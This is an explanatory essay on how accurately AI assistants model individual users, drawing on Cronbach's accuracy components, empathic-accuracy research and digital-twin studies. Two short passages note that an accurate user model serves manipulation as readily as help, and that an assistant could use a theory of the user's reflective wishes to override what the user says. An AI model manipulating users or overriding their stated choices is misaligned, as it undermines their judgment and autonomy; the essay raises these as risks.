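# How accurate an AI's model of a person must be to serve them well

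## What is a model of a person, and what makes it accurate?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for people who ask in ordinary language. Most assistants today run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Different people can need different answers to the same request, so an assistant also needs a user model, which is the set of beliefs, stored or formed on the spot, that it holds about the person it is helping. "Belief" here means any information or assumption about the user that changes the answer, and doesn't imply that the assistant has a mind. Psychologists have studied the equivalent problem between people, how well one person reads another, since at least the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

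When a user asks an assistant to "write an email asking my manager for a week off in March," a good draft depends on facts, such as the manager's name and how much leave the user has left. It also depends on passing states, since a user who is nervous about asking needs something different from one who is typing between two meetings. Lasting preferences matter too (some people always write three plain lines), and so do goals, which here include the week off and perhaps a promotion due in April. The user's knowledge and ability also matter, including whether they know the company's leave rules and whether their English is good enough to judge the tone of a draft. The user states almost none of this in the request, so an assistant has to fill in the gaps to write anything, if only by assuming the usual case.

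Research systems describe the user in similar ways. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which trains language models on simulated users, separates a stable part of the user's state (long-term goal, beliefs, values, background constraints) from a changing part (short-term intent, emotion, and any unresolved tension between competing wants). The tension is worth including because someone can want the week off and also not want to be a person who asks for things.

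### Stored beliefs and beliefs formed on the spot

An assistant keeps some information about a user in a memory that lasts across conversations. It forms the rest during a conversation and may lose it when the conversation ends. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) distinguishes the user's current condition, a short-term memory of the session, and a long-term memory of preferences, histories and goals.

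A system can remember a user correctly and still form a false belief about them when it handles a request. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what a system stores about a user from what it assembles from that store for one request. The system may not copy its records directly, and it can assemble different pictures of the user from the same records for different requests. In the email case, a saved note that the user likes blunt feedback could lead the system to assume that the user wants to be blunt with the manager.

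Language models also form beliefs about a user that aren't stored in any record. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed three small language models a conversation, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including continent, education and trust in AI. The researchers then trained a code of 128 numbers to reproduce the model's answers, and altered the code to see the effect. In their illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifts the travel suggestions toward cheaper options. Users who review and correct their saved memories won't find these beliefs there. Holmov and colleagues point out that such beliefs reflect who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is.

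Beliefs about a person differ in how well supported and how current they are. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) classifies the evidence for a preference as established when the user has expressed it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised when newer evidence has replaced it. "Prefers short emails" could have any of the three labels, and an assistant should act on it differently in each case.

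### What it means to serve someone well

Accuracy matters here because it helps an AI serve a person well, which means advancing aims they would endorse, leaving their decisions to them, and not manipulating them.

AI companies have written down something close to this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says a helper should attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, and to the unstated standards an answer should meet. It accepts reliance on the assistant that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should work to understand users' goals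 and help them make their own best decisions, without steering them with an agenda. Both documents describe what the companies intend and are not evidence of how the models behave.

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgment instead of informing it. An accurate model of a user is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them, so accuracy alone cannot measure how well an AI serves them.

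### Accurate about what?

What a person says now, what they choose, and what they would want on reflection can differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (the ones a person's choices imply), ideal preferences, interests and values. A user model can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

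The most familiar gap is between what a person tells an AI to do and what they intend. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

They also measured how well a person's statements and past choices predict what they will choose next. 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 further choices themselves. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, while an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as one given the instructions. The difference is small, and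 lotteries cover only a narrow part of what people want. But when an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, which suggests that the preferences can be put into words but people struggle to do it. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

Specific feedback such as "That was too long" is better evidence about a user than a high score for conciseness on a settings page. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first reported how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who cared more about a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on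 the text features meant to capture it. By contrast, people's specific requests about length did match their ratings. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more.

An assistant has good reasons not to simply trust people's choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the user of an online platform as two systems, one impulsive and one reflective. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user continues to the next item, even if the reflective system would rather leave. More time on the platform may therefore mean that the user is better off or worse off, and even detailed records of behaviour may not be enough to tell which. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that the preferences behind choices may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to fit what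 people can get). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On this account, preferences are good evidence of those values, norms and reasons, but they are not what an assistant should serve.

This favours taking what a person would want on reflection as the target, and the definition of good service above leans the same way. But this is the hardest target to check, because nobody can observe it, and an assistant that acts on a theory of it can use that theory to justify overriding what the person says. Leaving decisions to the user is partly a safeguard against that.

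*Vision* (2026), which concerns assistants that act without waiting for a request, notes that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may find several equally acceptable. In either case, the assistant has no single correct choice to predict. Failing to predict what the user picks does not mean it lacks information, and more data will not help.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they ask whether one person has judged another accurately. They need some measure of the truth, and Kenny (2021) lists the usual ones: the person's own report, reports by people who know them well, observed behaviour, and the average of other people's ratings. Each of these is also somebody's rating, so a claim that a user model is 90% accurate is incomplete without the standard used to measure it.

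### Why a single score misleads

Suppose the target is settled, and three users want answers with detail levels of 60, 70 and 80 on a 100-point scale. A set of predictions scores 100 minus its average error.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail wanted | 60 | 70 | 80 | | |
| Same prediction for all | 70 | 70 | 70 | 6.7 | 93.3 |
| Separate predictions | 40 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

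Suppose three people's true scores are 60, 70 and 80. Predicting 70 for everyone gives a much smaller average error than predicting 40, 50 and 60, even though it uses no knowledge of them as individuals. The second set of predictions ranks the three people perfectly and gets the distances between them right. Its only error is that every number is 20 points too low.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach worked out the general form of this problem in a paper of 1955. An earlier version is Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*. His setting is a judge who predicts how several people will answer several questions. He squares the judge's errors, adds them up, and shows by algebra that the total splits into four parts. Imagine an assistant predicting how much detail, formality and humour each of its users wants:

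- Elevation is the error in the overall level. Are the predictions too high or too low on the whole?
- Differential elevation is the error about which users give higher answers than others across all the questions.
- Stereotype accuracy concerns the typical profile, for instance that people in general want more detail than humour.
- Differential accuracy concerns what remains once the other three are taken out: that this user, unlike most, wants jokes and very little detail.

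Despite their names, all four components measure error, so lower is better. With only one question, as in the table, only elevation and differential elevation remain. Predicting 70 for everyone gives an average squared error of 66.7, all of it differential elevation. Predicting 40, 50 and 60 gives 400, all of it elevation. Adding 20 to each of those predictions makes them perfect, but adding a constant to the uniform 70 cannot reduce its error.

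If the assistant has to write to all three people today, the uniform 70 serves them better than the separate predictions, because nobody gets an answer more than 10 points from what they wanted. The ranking in the separate predictions is useful when the assistant must decide who gets the long version, or once some feedback has revealed the 20-point offset.

Cronbach objected that researchers treated single scores as evidence of insight. In one study he discusses, group members predicted what percentage of their group would agree with various statements, and leaders did better than the rest. The leaders may have understood their groups' attitudes, or they may just have used the right part of the percentage scale. The score alone doesn't show which. People can also be taught averages easily. In another study, people estimated how many test-takers would pass each item of an ability test. The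 poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the items' true difficulty. After they learned the difficulty of a few items, the correlation rose to 0.73, the same as the best judges' initial correlation. According to Kenny, Cronbach's critique "killed accuracy research for a generation".

When the work resumed, many researchers settled on a simpler division. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* defines normative accuracy as seeing how a person resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as seeing how the person differs from it. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* illustrates the need for this division with the example of Paige, who forms an accurate impression of Tyler. She may have picked up cues from Tyler, or she may have described a typical person, whom Tyler resembles, as most people do. To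 tell which, researchers subtract the average profile from Tyler's profile and check whether Paige's impression corresponds to what is left. *Who Did I Swipe On?* applies this method to online dating.

Distinctive accuracy can even increase at the expense of normative accuracy. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* tests a theory that people who try hard to be accurate gain distinctive accuracy and lose normative accuracy. A high normative score is also ambiguous because the average profile is flattering, so a judge who thinks well of everybody will match it without knowing much about people.

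Tests of AI systems can mislead in the same way. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) observe that one prediction for everyone can score high whenever people differ little. As a simple check, they suggest shuffling the predictions among the people, which removes any knowledge of individuals but leaves the averages and the spread unchanged.

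### Calibration

An assistant also needs to know how far to trust its beliefs. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it makes 100 guesses about whether a user wants the short version of an answer, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated if about 80 of them are correct, and overconfident by 25 percentage points if only 55 are.

A real system's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI had to work out which piece a person was referring to and put it in place. The model gave its actions an average probability of 97%, but it was right 53% of the time. Asking it separately for its beliefs about what the person meant produced better-calibrated probabilities.

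Calibration is different from accuracy. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) adjusted the confidence of a system that predicts what the user of an assistive device intends to do next. This reduced miscalibration about tenfold without changing accuracy. A model can also be calibrated without having learned anything about the individual. If 80% of all users want the short version, an assistant that guesses "short, 80% sure" for every user is perfectly calibrated.

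Still, confidence and individual accuracy both matter when an assistant decides how differently to treat people. Cronbach showed that the spread of a judge's predictions should equal the true spread multiplied by the correlation between predictions and truth. He had in mind a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 16 points. If the teacher knows the average and makes estimates that correlate 0.40 with the real scores, the best spread is 0.40 × 16, or 6.4 points, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 14.7. Giving the estimates a standard deviation of 16 raises the typical error to 17.5, which is worse than the error of 16 from giving every pupil the average.

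Cronbach's practical advice went against the teacher training of his day. He thought teachers should set different arithmetic work for different pupils, because they can usually judge past achievement in arithmetic well. But he thought it a great mistake to treat pupils differently based on a quality that is hard to judge, such as creative potential in art. An assistant that has seen two messages from a user is much closer to the second case, so for most of what it might infer, the answer that suits most people is the better starting point.

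## How well do people read one another?

People practise reading each other all their lives, so their accuracy is a useful benchmark for an assistant's. That accuracy is modest. In the best-known laboratory test, strangers earn about a fifth of the available points and close friends less than a third. Asking the other person usually raises accuracy, but trying harder to imagine their point of view doesn't.

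### Measuring empathic accuracy

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the test around 1990. It measures empathic accuracy, which is how closely someone's reading of another person's thoughts or feelings matches what that person reports. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers film two people having a conversation.
2. Each person watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
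3. Each person watches again. This time the recording stops at the moments the other person marked, and the viewer guesses what the other was thinking or feeling.
4. Judges compare each guess with the original entry. They give 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content.
5. The researchers divide the points earned by the points available and multiply by 100.

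In an example from *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007), the person on film had written "BORED!" The guess "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned 1 point, and a guess that the person felt bored and uncomfortable earned 2. Someone who half-captures four thoughts out of ten and misses the other six therefore scores 20%, the same as someone who gets two fully right and misses the other eight.

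Ickes gave typical scores in an interview with Bye (2011), *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* Strangers average about 20% in a first conversation, and close friends about 30%. Married couples score the same as friends or slightly higher. People who have only the general theme of the conversation and some stereotypes to guide them get about 5%. Hardly anyone scores above 60%. *Mind-Reading Accuracy in Intimate Relationships* (Thomas and Fletcher, 2003) compared dating partners, friends and strangers, and also found that accuracy rose with acquaintance.

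Knowing someone for years doesn't guarantee a higher score, though. Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016), in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, filmed 155 couples, together for 12 years on average, as they discussed a disagreement for 11 minutes. Men and women averaged between 19% and 22%, about what Ickes reports for strangers, and individual scores ranged from 0% to 68%. Conflict may make partners harder to read, or less willing to read each other. The researchers also used a different method, stopping the recording every 90 seconds rather than at moments the partners had picked out.

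Friends seem to read each other better than strangers do because of what they already know about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 experiment in which Stinson and Ickes compared male friends with male strangers. They traced the friends' advantage to knowledge from earlier conversations, rather than to similar personalities or greater involvement in the current one.

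Most of the remaining information comes from words and voice. Hall and Schmid Mast gave students 16 short clips in different forms. Students who saw and heard the clips earned 28% of the points, as did those who only heard them. Students with a transcript earned 19%, and students with silent video earned 13%. An assistant that reads typed messages is in much the same position as the students with the transcript.

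Hall and Schmid Mast also shuffled some students' guesses among the clips, which cut the score to 6%. The students had evidently picked up something about each moment. But anyone who knows how most people feel when someone keeps interrupting them can guess what a person feels in such a moment without knowing that person, so this isn't yet individual accuracy.

The test scores guesses against the person's own report, because nobody else has access to the thought. Hall and Schmid Mast warn that people may partly reconstruct their thoughts while watching themselves on film. If their own recorded words influence what they write down, the scoring will favour guessers who pay attention to words.

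A high score doesn't imply that a person is kind. Some researchers now prefer the name "inferential accuracy", and *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who reads an opponent to take their money.

### Does it help to imagine the other person's point of view?

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 participants to predict the results of experiments on how accurately people read one another. About 68% predicted that people told to imagine themselves in the other person's position would be more accurate than people given no such instruction. Another 16% predicted that they would be less accurate, and 16% expected no difference.

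The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or posture, chose a word to describe a pair of eyes, or tried to tell real smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth. In the next nine, they made predictions about a romantic partner or someone they had just met, mostly about how that person would rate activities, films, jokes, videos, art or statements of opinion. One of the nine was a role-play about a promotion, in which a manager and a boss each had to guess what the other thought.

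In the first 15 experiments, people told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and took longer to answer. Yet across all 25 experiments they were slightly less accurate than the control groups, by 0.23 standard deviations, which puts the average perspective-taker below roughly 59% of people in the control groups. The harm was not consistent, since perspective-taking lowered accuracy in one experiment with fake smiles but raised it when the experiment was repeated. The evidence that perspective-taking doesn't improve accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces it.

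Perspective-takers were a little less confident than the control group when judging strangers from pictures and videos, and about as confident when making predictions about partners and new acquaintances.

The first 15 experiments are weak evidence about everyday life, because people rarely have to read a stranger from a photograph of their eyes. Skill at such tasks may not carry over. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* (Flykt, Dewari and colleagues, 2023) found only a weak link between recognising expressions of emotion and inferring unspoken thoughts and feelings. Perspective-taking also didn't help in the nine experiments with partners and acquaintances, which are closer to ordinary life.

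Everyone in the control groups was also trying to predict another person's mind, so the experiments tested the effect of trying harder to imagine it. They don't show that considering other people is useless. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, gives the example of Tony Hayward, the head of BP, who said "I would like my life back" after many people had lost their livelihoods because of his company's oil spill. Thinking about his audience for a moment could have reminded him of something he already knew, though it could not have taught him anything new about them.

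### Why less self-centred guesses are not always better

People often use their own view as a guide to someone else's, which psychologists call projection. Eyal and colleagues tested it with a story about a girl named Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Vicki should look in the blue container first, but people who know where the violin is tend to assign some probability to her looking in the red one. In four experiments, perspective-taking lowered that probability by 4 to 11 percentage points.

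Projecting less helps in this story because the participant knows something Vicki doesn't. In ordinary life it can make guesses less accurate. Suppose Ana rates bowling 6 out of 7 and guesses that her partner would also say 6. Then she remembers that her partner is a different person and lowers the guess to 4. This halves her error if the true answer is 2, but if it is 6, her guess was right and is now off by 2. She becomes more accurate overall only if she can tell which things they disagree about.

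Couples agree about a lot, and Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other better by giving their own answers. In their own experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as the participants did. These participants projected more but were not significantly less accurate. Less self-centred bias is therefore not evidence of a better model of the other person.

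Stereotypes can make people's guesses about one another more or less accurate. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) asked 326 white American students to guess the thoughts of men from the Middle East during filmed interviews. Accuracy averaged only 9%, but the more stereotyped guesses were more accurate, the opposite of what Hodges and Kezer had expected. An earlier study had found the same with new mothers, whom people expect to be short of sleep and in love with their babies. Hodges and Kezer suspect that the students' stereotypes were milder than they had assumed, since many were neutral or even flattering. A stereotype is a guess about the average member of a group, so it helps when that guess is right and the person is close to the average.

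When the stereotype is wrong, thinking harder about the other side can make things worse. Epley and his colleagues had people represent four fishing groups that shared a shrinking stock of cod. After a 25-minute discussion, everyone decided how much to catch. Some participants first considered what each of the other groups would think was fair. They became more distrustful and planned to catch more, because they imagined the other groups were more selfish than they really were. Ickes said in his interview with Bye that men who abuse their wives tend to believe that women constantly have critical, rejecting thoughts about men, and that they read a distressed woman less accurately than other husbands do.

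A belief that was once correct can also mislead. Epley gave his wife, who loves dolphins, a day as an animal handler at an aquarium. She had given birth two months earlier and was exhausted, so she returned the present. He knew her lasting preferences but overlooked her current situation.

### Asking instead of imagining

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared perspective-taking with perspective-getting, which means learning someone's point of view by asking them or sharing their situation. They recruited 104 couples, together for 10 years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a 7-point scale. One group of predictors used whatever method they liked. A second group spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were that partner. A third group spent five minutes asking their partner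 about the statements, and the partner answered in conversation without giving numbers.

| | Any method | Imagining the partner's day | Asking about all 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual ratings | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Average error, in scale points | 1.46 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| Ratings predicted exactly | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Ratings they thought they had predicted exactly | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

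This is an easy test of asking people what they think, and Epley compares it to getting the answers from the teacher just before an exam. Yet people who had discussed every statement minutes earlier predicted fewer than half of the ratings exactly. A listener who hears someone's opinion still has to work out how strongly they hold it.

Other couples discussed only half of the statements. They improved on those but did no better than the control group on the rest. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so knowing someone's answer about paying in cash was little help in predicting their answer about living in London. With more closely related questions, one answer would help predict more of the others.

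The couples were badly calibrated. Across all the groups, they thought they had predicted 13.7 ratings exactly but had predicted 6.2. Those who had asked were not significantly more confident than the rest, so confidence gave the couples no reason to prefer asking, the method that worked. Familiarity can encourage the same overconfidence. Big Think describes an experiment by Savitsky and colleagues (2011) in which 24 couples, married for over 14 years on average, understood each other's ambiguous phrases no better than strangers did.

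Sharing someone's situation can also reveal more about their feelings than watching them does. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) asked people to estimate a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. Some watched the stranger's face, and others looked at the same pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, but people overestimated how much they could learn from faces and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing. That similarity suggests that much of the gain was average-person accuracy, since looking at a picture shows how most people would feel about it but may reveal little about someone who feels differently.

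Asking people can reveal facts that nobody had guessed. Epley recounts how an American unit in Afghanistan advertised a phone number for reporting Taliban fighters and received few calls. The officers guessed that people didn't know the number or didn't want to inform. When they finally talked to the residents, they learned that many had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the phone towers before coming into town.

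Answers have limits too. As Eyal and colleagues note, people may not tell the truth and may not know their own minds.

People also often fail to ask one another, even when they easily could. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three experiments on this. In the first, participants predicted how happy a partner would be with various divisions of an imaginary sum of money, and they could message the partner at any time. Only 12 of 46 asked anything, and they were no more accurate than the rest. But the partner was following the researchers' script, and the "correct" answers were the averages of 26 other people's ratings. Participants therefore had to predict how people in general feel about money, and their own reactions were already a good guide to that.

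In the other two experiments, asking did improve predictions. When participants predicted how expensive someone would find certain products, most asked something but only 23% asked thoroughly. When they predicted attitudes on a wide range of topics, 70% asked something and 12.5% asked thoroughly. Confidence made people less likely to ask, and telling them that asking was the best strategy did not make them ask more.

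Pride may be part of the reason. The same researchers cite studies in which gift-givers wrongly expect a present from a wish list to please the recipient less than one they came up with themselves. Asking seems less thoughtful to the givers than guessing.

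## Do AI systems know the individual or only the average person?

Language models outscore people on standard tests of understanding feelings. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports results on five such tests for six models that are now old, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the studies that first validated the tests averaged 56%.

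The size of the lead depends on the test and on the people in the comparison. In Williams and Rosman's *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored 80% and psychology students 71% on a test that describes situations and asks what emotion each would cause. On another test, about misunderstandings, white lies and double bluffs, three models earned full marks, but the best human group was eight-year-olds. On a third, which asks for the emotion in pictures of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and Italian master's students 67%, a difference that could be chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 40%.

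These tests are about invented characters and strangers' faces, and each question has one right answer, so anyone who knows how people usually react can do well. A high score is therefore evidence that a model is accurate about the average person. To measure its accuracy about individuals, researchers have to compare its predictions about real people with those people's own answers.

### Simulating particular people

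A digital twin is a language model given information about a specific person and told to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI first interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and views on society. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

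People usually quote a figure of 85% for these twins, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative. Participants didn't always repeat their answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their original answers and their twin matches 68% of the original answers, the twin scores 85%.

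This adjustment is reasonable, because nobody can fully predict answers that change within two weeks. But it also flatters predictions that ignore the person. The latest version of the study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the figures needed to check:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
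| Demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on the relative scale. Twins built from the interview close half of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and twins built from the interview and survey together close two thirds. The twins capture some information about individuals, but much less than "87%" or "92%" suggests.

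Two studies of a second set of twins reached opposite conclusions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic choices. Twins that used these records matched people's answers to other questions with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Much the same team then invited the participants back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). For each of 164 outcomes, they checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was only 0.20.

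### Separating the person from the average

Ahn and colleagues explain the disagreement by splitting each answer into parts. If people rate a policy at 50 out of 100 on average and Maria rates it at 80, the item mean is 50 and her deviation from it is 30. If she rates the policy at 70 a month later, some of that deviation was noise, the part that changes from one occasion to the next, rather than stable signal, the part that persists.

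The stable signal has two parts. The first, which Ahn and colleagues call the person signal, is a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers than others to almost every question. The second is specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. These parts roughly correspond to Cronbach's differential elevation and differential accuracy. Most of what an assistant needs to know about a user is probably question-specific, since it can't learn much about how someone wants an email written from their general tendency to give high ratings.

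The researchers applied this split to four public datasets. In each, they compared a language model's predictions with a baseline, the average of other people's answers to the same question.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| The 19 follow-up studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
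| US political survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The baseline outperformed the models in all four, but this alone doesn't show that the models capture nothing about individuals. The baseline used other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't have, so a model could predict how Maria differs from others and still do worse than the baseline by misjudging the average. The last column is the better test because it measures only deviations from the average, and the models explain little of them.

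The model's predictions do contain some information specific to each person. When the researchers swapped the predictions among participants in the follow-up studies, the share of variance the model explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

Noise cannot explain the poor result either. Twin-2K-500 asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The question-specific part made up 54.8 percentage points of this and the person signal only 6.4. The model recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, and would have recovered more if they had contained no noise.

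That 58% shows that one direct answer, though noisy, was far more informative than hundreds of answers to other questions. It isn't a fair target for a system that has never asked the question.

The split also explains the opposite verdicts on the Twin-2K-500 twins. When Ahn and colleagues recalculated Toubia and colleagues' measure, the item mean reached 93% of people's own consistency, compared with 89% for the twins. Peng and colleagues' measure gives no credit for a prediction that is the same for everyone, such as the item mean. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 experimental papers in favour of such simulations. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean would have done.

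### More data, newer models and further training

More information about a person helps a model tell people apart, but only a little. In the follow-up studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of more than 500 answers.

Personal information barely improves ordinary accuracy. Peng and colleagues report 73.4% accuracy with no personal information, 74.6% with demographics and 74.8% with all the personal information, while random answers scored 62.9%. Predictions can get the differences between people right without coming closer to anyone's actual answer, as in the earlier example of three users who want different amounts of detail.

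The kind of information can matter more than the amount. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that interview transcripts generally improved predictions of how consumers respond to advertising, compared with demographics alone. But AI-led interviews produced richer material than static ones without making the predicted ratings or rankings more accurate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires. The records most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the complete set, and demographics did much worse.

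Newer models did not reliably do better at distinguishing people. With the full record, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.2% and 3.4% of the variance in deviations, about the same as GPT-4.1 at its usual settings. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Its digital twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers suspected that the profiles had too little to do with the questions, so they added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where a person's party should be informative. Richer profiles and newer models improved some measures there too, but didn't reliably reduce how many real people the researchers would need to ask.

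Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) gave the twins a more realistic range of answers as a group but made them less accurate as individuals. After training on human answers, GPT-4.1's predictions in the follow-up studies varied 93% as much as people's answers did, up from 63%. But the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7. In a similar comparison in Twin-2K-500, which used a smaller model, that signal fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

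A third fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on the studies it was trained on, but only 0.7% on new studies. An ordinary small model without that training explained 1.8% on the new studies.

### People who fit their profiles too well

A model can also treat what it knows about a person as more informative than it is. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models a profile of each of 14,000 respondents to a survey in 28 European countries. The profiles included the respondent's country and personal values, and the models then answered 15 attitude questions on topics such as trust and redistribution.

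The profiles explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers but, on the same scale, 62% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Yet the correlation between the models' answers and those of the people they were imitating was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

Part of this was unavoidable, because the profiles explained so little that even an ideal prediction from them would have correlated only about 0.44 with people's answers. The more worrying problem for an assistant is that the models placed different people too far apart. By Cronbach's rule, described earlier, predictions that correlate 0.28 with the truth should vary only 28% as much as the truth does. The reported variances imply that Gemini's answers varied more than 90% as much as people's. An assistant that made this mistake would change its help too much because of a few facts about the user.

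Real people also combine opinions in ways that their profiles don't predict. Suchecki and Florès estimate that people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the models' answers along about five. Asking a model the same question again did little to restore the missing variety.

Removing a fact from the profile may not solve the problem. For 13 of the 15 questions, when the researchers withheld the attribute that had most influenced the answers, the next most influential one became the main influence. If a user deletes one saved detail from an assistant's memory, the assistant might still make much the same assumptions from the others.

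The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies erred in a similar direction. Their answers were closer to those of twins given only demographic data than to those of the people they modeled. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, so relying on these predictions would serve some users worse than others.

### Where the models do better

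The models have done better when the profile bears directly on the question. In Twin-2K-500, people said how strongly they supported ten policies, and stable, question-specific signal made up 55.7% of the variance in their deviations. The model recovered 13.4 percentage points of this variance. On 29 unrelated questions, where the signal made up nearly as much of the variance, it recovered only 0.4 points. In the political survey, the model explained about 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but almost none in patriotism.

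In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using up to several hundred earlier answers for each person. On 183 other questions from the survey, the best twins' answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the real people's, compared with 0.20 in Peng and colleagues' studies. More data helped less once the twins had the most informative three quarters of it. The survey covers work, family and household matters, where many answers probably follow from others and so would be easier to predict than reactions to a new experiment.

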